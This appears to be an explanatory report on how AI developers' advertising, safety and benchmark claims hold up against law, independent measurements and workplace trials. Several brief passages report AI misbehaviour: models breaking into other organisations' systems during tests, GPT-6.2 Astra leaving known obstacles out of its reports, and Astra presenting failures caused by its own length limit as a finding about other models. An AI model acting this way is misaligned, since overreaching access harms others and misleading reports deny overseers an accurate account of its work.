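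Claims about productivity often rest on users' own reports. Microsoft advertised that 67% to 75% of users of its Copilot assistant said it made them more productive. The National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertisements, concluded in June 2025 that the figures showed that users felt more productive but did not establish a measured gain. Perceived and measured gains can differ widely. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. Newer tools may well save programmers time, though the amount would have to be measured.

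Companies also describe a model as capable of everything after testing it on some things. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, an announcement on OpenAI's forum, opened with "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you." Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks that gives partial credit, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, another test of office work. These scores were strong compared with earlier models' scores, but they contradict the claim that Astra can do anything a user can do on a computer. At launch, it also refused some work by design, such as writing code to exploit a software flaw.

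OpenAI worded a claim about GPT-6.2 Astra more carefully. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the company said it "believes" the model is the best in the world for scientists, and cited record scores on two science benchmarks. "Believes" makes the claim harder to disprove without adding evidence. Scientists also choose questions, handle samples and notice faulty instruments, so the scores support a narrower claim about the kinds of work the benchmarks test.

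### The American test for an advertisement

US advertising law has no special standard for AI, so the FTC applies the same rules to AI products as to other products.

1. **What does the advertisement convey?** The FTC considers the overall impression on a reasonable customer, including anything the advertiser implies. A footnote can't rescue a false headline.
2. **Is the claim factual?** A factual claim is one that evidence could prove or disprove. The law tolerates vague praise, known as puffery, because reasonable customers don't rely on it.
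3. **What evidence did the advertiser hold when it made the claim?** The advertiser needs a reasonable basis before it publishes, so a study it carries out afterwards comes too late. If it cites tests, it must have tests at least as good as the ones it describes.

How much evidence counts as reasonable depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. A company that says its chatbot can check drug doses needs much stronger evidence than one that says its chatbot can suggest names for a pet.

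In OpenAI's sales post, "Unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" is probably puffery, at least for judgment, which has no agreed unit. The 89% reduction in mishaps is a factual claim, and OpenAI had the test results when it published the figure. But a customer might reasonably take the post to mean that its own staff would see the same reduction, and OpenAI's results with its standard protections point to a smaller one. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by writing, "In deliberately hard tests, Astra had 89% fewer unintended outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol without our standard protections, and about 60% fewer with them."

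### Who enforces the rules

| Route | Who begins it | What decides the case | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | The agency | Whether the claim was misleading or lacked a reasonable basis | An order to stop, sometimes with refunds |
| Competitor's lawsuit | A rival company | Whether the rival can prove that the claim is false or misleading and likely to hurt it | A court order or damages |
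| National Advertising Division | A rival, or the division itself | Whether the advertiser can produce adequate support | A recommendation, with referral to the FTC if the advertiser refuses to take part or comply |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The agency | Whether a false or misleading statement would matter to an investor | Penalties or a ban from running public companies |

In September 2024, the FTC announced a group of AI cases called Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had sold "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. Other cases involved sellers who promised that AI would earn customers a steady income from online shops. In its case against one of these sellers, Ascend,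 the FTC estimated that customers lost at least $25 million.

Most of the FTC's targets have been small sellers like these, not the laboratories that build leading models. A false promise of income makes a comparatively easy case because the agency can point to customers who lost their savings. Leading laboratories are harder to pursue because they publish long documents about their tests, employ lawyers to check their wording, and mix numbers with praise that no court would treat as fact. The lack of cases against them is therefore weak evidence that their advertising is accurate. The existing cases do show the standard a laboratory would have to meet. The FTC's order against Workado required the company to have reliable evidence for any future claim about its detector's accuracy and to retain that evidence.

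A rival company has the expertise to spot a bad comparison and a reason to object to it. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra by name with Claude Fable 5.2, claiming a score 5.5 points higher on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. It disclosed that Fable's results left out nine tasks in which a fallback model had taken over. Comparisons this specific are the easiest to challenge under the Lanham Act, the federal law that lets companies sue over false advertising. But a rival usually has to prove that the claim is false, not just that the advertiser had no evidence for it. It may also hesitate to sue if its own launch posts could be challenged in the same way.

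In an industry review, the advertiser has to provide evidence for its claims. The National Advertising Division found in April 2025 that Apple had implied that new features, including the improved Siri, were "available now" when they were not. It recommended that Apple change or drop the claim. Apple disagreed with some of the findings but said it would follow the recommendations. The division cannot impose fines, and a review may finish after a campaign has already influenced customers. Apple had withdrawn the Siri advertisement before the division issued its findings.

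The SEC brings cases over exaggerated claims made to investors. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $400,000 between them over false statements about their use of AI. In a more serious case, the founder of Nate, a shopping app, raised more than $42 million and told investors that AI completed customers' purchases. The SEC and federal prosecutors alleged in April 2025 that workers overseas had completed them by hand and that the rate of automation was effectively zero. These are plain cases of AI washing, in which a company claims its AI does something it does not. A laboratory with a capable model is more likely to overstate how reliably the model works, which is harder to prove.

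### The states' suits over ChatGPT

State consumer-protection laws also cover promises of safety. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

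"Industry-leading" is a comparison with OpenAI's competitors and doesn't establish whether ChatGPT was safe. A company could have the best protections available and still have made safety claims to parents that went beyond what it knew. Harmful conversations also don't show how often such failures happen. A court deciding whether OpenAI deceived people would need to compare what the company conveyed about safety with what it knew at the time.

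OpenAI's later test results support the claim that Astra is safer than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult cases, but not that it is safe. Astra did better in all six categories of a test for users under 18, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. OpenAI ran the test with its protections for teenagers in place and warned that the results do not estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use. The results also can't show what OpenAI knew about earlier versions of ChatGPT, since Astra came out three months after Florida sued.

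### Warnings to users

Developers could reduce the harm from exaggerated claims by warning people when they rely on an answer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models gave such warnings. They put 500 medical questions to successive language models and showed image-reading models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They then searched the answers for a statement that the model was not a doctor or could not replace one. For the medical questions, the share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to just under 1% in 2025. For the images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1%.

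The researchers found that models which read the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. A more accurate model can still be dangerous when it is wrong, and a confident answer with no warning gives a patient no reason to check it. A developer could argue, with some merit, that better models need fewer warnings and that people stop reading warnings they see repeatedly. The study counted disclaimers but did not measure whether anyone acted on them, so it can't show how much protection patients lost.

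*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the wording matters. In the experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. A notice under every chat that the model can make mistakes can't have quite this effect, because it applies equally to good and bad answers. Expressing doubt in an answer helps only if the model does so more often when it is wrong, so a developer should test for that before relying on it.

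Promotional claims about health make the missing warnings more important. In Astra's launch post, OpenAI called the model a major advance for health. The card's results are mixed across four versions of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. After adjusting for answer length, OpenAI found that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.2 points on the version for clinicians' work, 3.5 on the hard version and 1.3 on the main one. The two models tied at 95.5 on the fourth. OpenAI considers the clinicians' version the most informative and thinks the main one is close to its ceiling, so "advance" is fair. Patients would still learn more from knowing which kinds of question Astra gets wrong.

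### Warnings to investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks of the investment, and Anthropic did so at great length in October 2026. SEC rules discourage generic risks that could apply to any company, and they require a summary of no more than two pages when the risk section exceeds 15 pages. Lawyers still have good reasons to include every risk, because investors may sue over an omitted one if the share price falls but rarely sue because a company listed too many.

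A list of risks is most misleading when it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned investors that privacy problems could hurt its business after it had privately discovered a flaw that exposed users' data. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over this. The same applies to AI developers. By the time Anthropic filed, it had publicly reported that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, so a warning that models "might" act outside their limits would have given investors too little information unless it mentioned those incidents.

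Broad warnings can inform people who compare them over time. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen found that American companies that substantially changed the wording of their regular filings tended to have lower share returns afterwards. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Prices took months to react, so most investors had apparently not noticed the changes. Anthropic's first filing has 93 pages of possible risks but no predecessor for comparison. A careful reader may learn more from the next one, for example if the company moves a risk up the list or replaces "could" with "has".

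The same pages, which Anthropic wrote for investors, are less useful to customers. A hospital considering Claude wants to know how often the model misreads a chart. To help the hospital, a warning has to name a task and a failure, and either give the failure rate or state that the company has not measured it.

### Predictions that have come due

Executives' forecasts influence investment and policy long before anyone can check them. A few have had time to come true or fail.

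| Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019: more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with safety monitors in the cars | Far too optimistic |
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, January 2022: even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | GPT-4 could answer such questions the following year | Too cautious |
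| Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, mid-2022: OpenAI would need two or three years to build a model that could pass an advanced school biology exam | OpenAI did it in a few months | Too cautious |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025: AI would write 90% of code within three to six months | Not true of software in general by September 2025, though Amodei later said it was true at Anthropic | Too optimistic as most people understood it |
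| Sam Altman, OpenAI, June 2025: 2026 would probably bring systems that can work out novel insights | By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had helped to solve long-open mathematical problems, and OpenAI had published new results on the gaps between prime numbers | Correct |

The table can't show how often executives are right, because its examples are well known and people remember striking failures and successes better than ordinary forecasts. It does show that executives have erred in both directions. A reader who discounted every bold forecast would have been right about robotaxis but wrong about mathematics.

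Amodei did not specify whose code his forecast covered, so he could later point to his own company's code while critics pointed to everyone else's. LeCun's defenders can similarly argue that answering a question about a table is not the same as understanding tables. Both disputes would be smaller if the speakers had named a test in advance.

Altman did better in October 2025, when he set a goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and warned that OpenAI might completely fail to reach it. There is no agreed test for such an intern, but in a related judgement in November 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI compared that level to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. By that definition, the company reached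 its goal at most about two months late, and perhaps on time if an internal model reached the threshold earlier. But OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result, so outsiders have reason to want their own test.

Some remarks are too vague to test. At Astra's launch, OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When they asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he replied, "I think it might be about this model." He neither defined AGI nor said what result would prove him wrong.

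### When a warning helps to sell

Critics have accused AI companies of using fear as advertising since at least GPT-2. People who hear that a model could bring down a power grid may assume that it could also handle a company's accounts. In 2023, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, argued that some large companies were encouraging fear of human extinction to bring about strict rules that would burden competitors that give their models away.

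OpenAI's sales post gives the critics some support because it uses a security warning as a selling point. To persuade businesses to buy Astra, the company told them that the model was the first to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's own framework. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

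Developers can reply that a statement may help sales and still be true. Before launch, Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for Sol, and in another test it found two flaws that were previously unknown. OpenAI also accepted costs that a publicity campaign would not require. It spends heavily on monitoring Astra's work with tools, and it made the public version refuse advanced security tasks that some customers would pay for. Concealing the danger would have been worse for the people whose systems were at risk. Some of the most prominent warnings also come from people with no model to sell, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

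The details of a warning are a better guide to whether it is marketing than guesses about motives, since a sincere executive may also welcome the attention. OpenAI tied its cybersecurity warning to named tests and specific restrictions, so outsiders can challenge the evidence and customers can see what changed. They cannot check a forecast of catastrophe that comes with no test, probability or change in the company's plans. Disclosures that make a product look worse are also hard to explain as marketing. One example is the disclosure that GPT-6.2 Astra leaves known obstacles out of its reports.

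## Checking developers' claims against independent measurements

A hospital or bank checking a developer's claim about a newly launched model has to find out whether others get the same score when they run the test, and whether the score supports what the developer says about the model's usefulness. If a developer reports 86% on a science test and outsiders also get about 86%, the score is sound, but the developer may still be wrong to say that the model will speed up a laboratory's work.

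### Repeating a published score

Epoch AI compared the published GPQA Diamond scores of eight leading models, one per developer, with results from its own runs of the test. Seven of the published scores came from the developers. Mistral had not reported one, so Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's figure that Mistral had endorsed. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error |
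|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

To judge whether a difference could be chance, Epoch AI divided it by the standard error of its own score. For GPT-5, this gives

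z = (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2 = 0.55

Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 59% of the time. A difference usually counts as statistically significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, and the z values for all eight were between −1 and 1.

A single comparison of this kind can detect only a large exaggeration. With standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, a published score has to differ from Epoch AI's by about 4 to 6 points for the difference to be statistically significant. An exaggeration of 3 points, which could put a model ahead of its rival in a launch post, would go undetected at least two-thirds of the time.

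Averaging the differences across all eight models gives a more precise estimate of 0.7 points. If their errors are independent, the standard error of that average is about 0.96 (the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, divided by eight), and the 95% interval runs from −1.2 to +2.5 points. This is consistent with all the developers reporting accurately, but also with their overstating scores by 2 points on average. Leaving out Mistral, which did not produce its own score, raises the average to 1.1 points and shifts the interval to between −0.9 and +3.1.

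Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation appears to be rare. That is a fair reading for large exaggerations on this test, but the comparison could easily have missed small ones. A quirk in Epoch AI's set-up could also have shifted all eight differences in the same direction, and testing more models in the same way would not reveal it.

The standard errors are also not ideal for this purpose. They account for luck in which questions the test contains, but both sides used the same 198 questions, so that luck affects both scores alike. The scores differ because of the settings and the randomness in the model's answers. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss model on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and settings, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, and it varied about as much when the settings stayed the same. A developer that runs the test once can therefore honestly report a score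 that is several points off. If developers published their models' answers to each question, outsiders could compare the runs question by question and detect smaller exaggerations.

### Studies that cover more benchmarks

Sam Donahue, a fellow in a research programme on AI safety, collected 194 pairs of scores from 15 benchmarks for SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026). In each pair, a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores averaged 5.0 points higher, with a 95% interval of 3.51 to 6.55. Donahue adds in *About This Project* (2026) that the difference did not vary significantly between American and Chinese companies.

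The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, language models did much of the matching of scores, and an audit of the method found 27 problems. The serious ones included a bias towards reasoning models and arbitrary cut-offs for discarding extreme values. If the matching sometimes paired a developer's score for a model that reasons at length with an outsider's score for a quicker version, the difference would have nothing to do with honesty. The same page presents a pair that differs by 0.2 points as typical of the average excess, which cannot be right if the average is 5.0. Many pairs also share a model or a benchmark, so the interval is too narrow unless Donahue allowed for this overlap.

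Reuel and colleagues audited public test results and found that most scores have only one source. Scores differed by more than their 5% threshold in 94 (51.9%) of the 181 groups of results that came from several organisations. In their wider count of results reported by more than one party, only 7.2% of cases had such differences, so the rate depends heavily on which results are compared. Chance alone can also push a difference past the threshold, because one different answer on a 15-problem mathematics competition changes the score by 6.7 points. Even when scores disagree, the difference does not show which one is too high.

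A developer could also train its model towards the tests it plans to report. The score would then repeat perfectly for anyone who ran the test and still overstate the model's general ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for this. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the research. Their method puts models and benchmarks on a common scale with the formula

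score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The researchers estimated models' capabilities twice, first from nine recent benchmarks on which at least one of eight large developers had published a score, and then from ten on which none had. The first estimate was 0.12 units higher. That difference would raise a score from 50% to 53% on a benchmark with a steepness of 1, and it corresponds to two or three months of progress by the leading models. When the researchers split the benchmarks at random, they got a difference at least as large between 10% and 37% of the time, depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale. The result is at most weak evidence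 that developers tune their models to the benchmarks they report. Even a real difference might not come from tuning, since developers may work hardest on the skills they consider worth reporting, such as programming.

### Why the studies can all be right

GPQA Diamond is a simple multiple-choice test, so developers have few settings to choose. Tests in which a model works as an agent have many more, and changing the software around the model can move a score by more than 10 points. Developers' scores can therefore closely match independent measurements on GPQA Diamond even if they average 5 points higher across 15 benchmarks and results often differ between organisations.

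Developers can also report scores that are too high without falsifying any results, by publishing only the highest one. Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 2.5 points from run to run, and a developer tries ten equally good settings and publishes the highest score. On average, that score will be about 3.8 points too high, so an outsider who reruns the winning setting will usually get a lower one.

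Türkoğlu's sample of 40 technical reports suggests that comparisons between rival models are especially easily distorted by differences in set-up. Developers reran the competing models under the same conditions as their own in only 8 reports, and in 22 they copied some or all of the competitors' scores from elsewhere. Türkoğlu found third-party tests of any kind in only 8 reports. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives an example from OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o. OpenAI reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after letting the model reason step by step, and compared it with rivals' scores obtained without such reasoning. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI disclosed the difference in a caption, but a reader who looked only at the chart would have attributed to the model 1.5 points that came from the test method.

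When a language model does the grading, the score also depends on which model is used. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had eleven models that can read images grade one another's conversations, then adjusted for answer quality and grader leniency. All eleven favoured their own work, by 2.6 points on average, and the weakest model overrated itself by 12.9 points. A developer that uses its own model as the grader may therefore publish a higher score than an outsider would get with a different grader.

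### Two cases in which the conditions mattered

In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place on LM Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Meta had entered an experimental version it had tuned for conversation. The publicly downloadable version later ranked about 32nd. Meta had labelled the entry experimental, but a company choosing a model would naturally assume that the ranking applied to the version it could use.

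*If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026), a blog post, argues that a leaderboard is meaningful only if developers enter the model they release. It adds that LM Arena is especially easy to exploit because tone, length and formatting can sway voters without making an answer more reliable. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, quote a later interview in which Yann LeCun, by then Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The remark is damaging because LeCun had been senior at the company, although he did not specify which scores he meant.

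Epoch AI's GPQA comparison could not have exposed the problem with Meta's leaderboard entry, because it covered a different test. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest excess of the eight models in that comparison, at 2.8 points, but that was only one standard error. Outsiders discovered the problem by comparing the version Meta had entered with the one it had released.

The other case concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark built by Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve more than 25% of the benchmark's problems, when no other model could solve more than about 2%. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI and Epoch AI had agreed to keep OpenAI's funding of the benchmark secret until the launch of o3. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

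When Epoch AI tested the o3 that customers received, in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of a larger set of problems. OpenAI had said at the announcement that it obtained its higher score "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it let the model do far more computing on each problem. A news report in BusinessGhana describes OpenAI's figure as probably an upper limit. Anyone who expected customers to get the same performance would have been badly misled, although a careful listener could have noticed the condition.

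Branford and Kraft argue that the arrangement over FrontierMath invalidates the idea of AI evaluation. The secrecy was a serious fault, because readers could not take OpenAI's role into account when judging its score, but it does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. The extra computing, the different version of the model and the changed set of problems could explain the lower result without cheating. A written agreement, disclosed with the first score, would have spared both companies much of the suspicion.

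Developers sometimes change the test. Reiter (2025), a computer scientist, complains that large developers adjust benchmarks and leaderboard rules to raise their scores, even on tests he respects, such as SWE-bench. OpenAI ran its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, an omission Epoch AI attributes to difficulties with the computing set-up. If a model solves 70% of the 477 problems, its score on all 500 would be between 66.8% (if it failed every missing problem) and 71.4% (if it solved them all). The omission could therefore account for a lead of 2 or 3 points over a rival that attempted all 500, but not a lead of 10.

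### When the outsider's score is too low

An independent score can be less accurate than the developer's own. Outsiders usually reach a model through an online service, and Epoch AI found that faults in these services were the biggest source of errors in its evaluations. It ran several models with published weights through different companies that host them. Some hosts returned errors or empty answers, and others cut answers short. One host did not receive the setting for how much reasoning the model should do, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three reasoning levels. In this experiment, Epoch AI counted an error that persisted after three retries as a wrong answer, though it normally resolves such errors before publishing a score.

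The testing setup can change a score by much more than a typical margin of error. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, differed by 23 percentage points depending on whether the tester used the company's own connection software or a common standard. Epoch AI also found that hosts had noticeably more trouble with a newly released model than with an established one, so independent scores are least reliable just after a launch, when readers most want them.

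If a developer gets a higher score than an outside evaluator because it knows how to run the model well, its score may be the better estimate of what the model can do, while the evaluator's score may be closer to what an ordinary customer will get. A safety assessor should give more weight to the developer's score, since a determined attacker may also find the better settings.

Test results can also understate ability because they go out of date. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. A defensible claim in spring that models cannot play the game well would have been wrong by autumn. Ho and colleagues' method also tends to overestimate a new benchmark's difficulty when nearly every model fails it, which makes the models look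 further from solving it than they are.

### From a score to useful work

Even a score that repeats exactly can be poor evidence of usefulness, because the test may not measure the skill its name suggests. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that the designers of more than half had used a disputed definition of the skill or none at all. For nearly half, the designers gave no evidence or argument that the test measured the skill. The review's researchers have published a checklist, which the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* summarises. Its advice includes defining the skill precisely and choosing test items that represent real conditions.

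Epoch AI tried a more direct approach by giving models its own employees' work. For the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The models had to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Graders marked each result against the requirements Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

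Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of their results if an employee had submitted it, so the score does not mean that either model could do 65% of the job. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. In a pilot experiment, for example, Astra limited the length of the tested models' answers so severely that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, although its own length limit had caused them. A customer who read only the polished write-up might not notice this mistake.

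*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the standard expected of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check itself would not have solved these problems.

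The trial gives a much better idea of office work than a multiple-choice exam does, but it covers only one research organisation and has so few tasks that even a large lead can be partly due to luck. If the gap between two models has a standard deviation of 25 points from task to task, the 95% margin on an average of 11 tasks is about 17 points, as large as Fable's lead. Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task before the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates its chart-making, which is good evidence that AI is useful for that work. No model met the standard on any of the remaining tasks, but that is partly because this one had been removed.

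The near-tie on the index also hides differences between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 at 164, but on software engineering alone, Fable scored 167 and Astra 164. By 23 October, Epoch AI listed Fable 5.1 at 166 overall, so a two-point gap is not a sound reason to choose one model over another.

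A different test of professional work ranked the newer models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but judged it bad at software engineering. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, built the test with 14 specialist companies and chose the fields where it expects AI to matter most. Both rankings may be correct for the work they cover, so a law firm would learn more from the results on GDPx's legal tasks than from either test's average score.

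### Measuring whether people work faster

Even a good test of a model's output does not show how much time the model saves, because someone has to write the instructions and correct the result. METR's 2025 trial measured the time directly. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had sped them up. Tasks with AI had actually taken 19% longer, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%.

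The result applied to early-2025 tools used by programmers who already knew the code well. METR reported on a larger follow-up in February 2026. Programmers who had returned from the first trial appeared to be about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though both estimates had confidence intervals that included zero. METR thought these figures were unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and others had held back the tasks they most wanted AI to help with.

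METR's November 2026 note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving every participant AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training program, and METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Because nobody worked without AI, the pilot measures the gain from a newer model, not from AI as a whole. The task also had a clear numerical goal, and Hong and colleagues found that models do best on that sort of work, so a company whose work depends on judgement should expect a different figure.

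### A procedure for judging a claim

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claimed that the model was better at using a computer than GPT-5.6 Sol and finished each task in about 47% less time. A business that wants Astra to update its customer records could check the claim like this:

1. Restate the claim so that evidence could contradict it. "Better" here means that Astra scored 72.6% and Sol 65.7% on one test, a lead of 6.9 points. Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75, which is indeed 47% less.
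2. Find the test. It is OSWorld 2.0, which gives partial credit. A model could earn 72.6% by finishing most tasks perfectly, or by leaving every task about a quarter undone. For customer records, those are very different results.
3. Check the set-up. OpenAI obtained the times from simulations, so the business's own waiting times may differ. It should also find out which settings and protections each model had, and whether it will get the same ones.
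4. Compute the margin. If the business treats the two scores as independent, the 95% margin on the lead is at most about 13 points for 100 tasks and 6.4 points for 400. The lead would therefore be clear with 400 tasks but not with 100. Comparing the models task by task could narrow the margin.
5. Look for a rerun by someone else, using the version that customers get. If the rerun gives a lower score, the business should check whether cut-off answers or a different set-up could explain it. Without a rerun, it should remember that developers' scores tend to be somewhat high. OpenAI ran both models here, so an excess common to both would not affect the lead.
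6. Compare the tasks with the intended use. Some computer tasks may resemble updating customer records, but the business's software, data and tolerance for mistakes are its own.

The business can answer the last point with a small trial. It could have Astra redo 50 past updates on copies of the records and count how many need no correction. If 40 need none, the 95% interval for Astra's success rate on such updates is about 67% to 89%. Staff should also time how long they spend checking and correcting the results, since the programmers in METR's trial did not realize, looking back, that AI had slowed them down.
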